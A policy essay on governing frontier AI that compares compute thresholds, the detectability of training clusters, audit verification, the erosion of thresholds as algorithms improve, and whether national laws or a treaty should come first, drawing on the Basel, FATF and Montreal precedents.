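| H100-equivalents | Visibility from outside | Time to 10²⁴ (MIRI's limit) | Time to 10²⁶ (threshold in American laws and bills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 29 days |
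| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Resembles ordinary buildings | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Almost none | 290 days | 79 years |

To evade a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer training a model in one place would need a site large enough for satellites to find. A developer could evade MIRI's limit with a single container in less than a year, which is why the draft would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 chips.

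Concealment makes detection harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the rest are traceable too, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. They could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public satellite images, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

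An audit requirement is easier to verify than a cap on training. It applies mainly to a few large, known companies, and the audits leave records. Other governments could ask for the auditors' reports without seeing the model, much as Basel members assess each other's bank rules. They would have to trust the auditors but would not have to search buildings for hidden training runs.

### Rules that date quickly or become a ceiling

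A threshold based on computation goes out of date as developers learn to train equally good models with less. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year, which would shorten this to just over one year. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which a limit on training does not cover.

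Members would therefore have to revise the numbers often. Miotti and Wasil's draft provides for a meeting at least once a year in Geneva, and other researchers think thresholds need a review every couple of months. FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, but it could move that fast because its recommendations are not binding law. If a treaty body changed a binding number, American courts might refuse to enforce it without a new statute or regulation, as one court did with the ozone treaty's decisions on methyl bromide.

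A fast amendment procedure also makes rules easier to loosen. Members could allow quick votes to tighten the rules and require a slower procedure to relax them. That would protect the rules against lobbying, but mistakes such as a threshold that catches harmless models would take longer to fix. The first version of any treaty is likely to contain some mistakes because the tests are still immature.

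Weak treaty terms could also become the most anyone will accept. American banks fought stricter capital rules by pointing out that the rules went beyond Basel. An AI treaty could expressly allow members to take stricter measures, as the Montreal Protocol does. That would make stricter rules legal under the treaty, but it wouldn't remove the political resistance, since Basel's standards are also only minimums and banks still used them to oppose stricter rules.

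In the United States, a weak treaty could give Congress or the courts grounds to set aside stronger laws in California or Illinois, because treaties override state law and the statutes that carry them out can too. The treaty would need a clause that protects those state laws.

Who writes the standards also matters, because rules that companies helped to write may require little beyond what they already do. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a U.S.-led coalition to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting their offer only if governments and civil society also took part and the results were enforceable.

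### Waiting for a crisis

Sceptics can point out that governments usually agree on strict rules only after a disaster. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the failure of a German bank in 1974 led to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The AI industry has already had one serious scare, the attack on Hugging Face, which has so far led to a voluntary accord and an unfinished bill in the United States.

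The ozone treaty is a partial exception. Governments signed it after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had caused alarm, but before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. They also built on a framework agreement from 1985. This precedent is an argument for drafting an AI treaty before the next policy window opens.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, gives a reason why waiting could be worse for AI than for banks. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Governments would then have to monitor every computer able to run the model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A warning can also backfire, since states that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. People who expect slower progress,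 or who think defences can keep up, have less reason to hurry than those who think such models are close.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, writes that FATF avoided the decades that ratifying a treaty can take. Wagman thinks AI governance should do the same and reward compliance with market access. This approach is faster to set up, but the rules then depend on national laws that each government can change.

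### National law first, or a treaty first?

People who favor passing national laws before a treaty can cite most of the reforms that lasted. The United States banned most CFC spray cans nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and passed a law to cut HFCs before it ratified the Kigali Amendment. Mexico opened much of its economy before NAFTA. In each case the treaty secured a policy that already had supporters at home.

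National law would also help an agreement work, because the US government cannot share reports of AI incidents that American companies do not have to make. Votes for a law are easier to find, since a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and a formal treaty needs 67 if every senator votes.

The first argument for a treaty is competition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic as saying that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause alone. On this view, a strict national law would not last, because G would grow with every foreign release. Chips and models also cross borders, so one country cannot enforce much by itself.

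Insisting on a treaty before passing domestic law risks getting neither. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that did not also set limits for developing countries. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, and never passed a national cap on emissions. Demanding that China act first, or at the same time, could delay American AI law in the same way.

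Whether a national law or a treaty should come first may depend on the rule. A company that must report incidents or protect whistleblowers loses little to foreign rivals, so a national law can come first. A company that must pause training for a long time could lose its lead, and few governments would keep such a rule without a matching promise from abroad. Audits could be closer to either kind of rule, depending on whether they take a few days or delay a release for months. Illinois will not require its first annual audits until 2028, so nobody yet has good evidence of how long they take.
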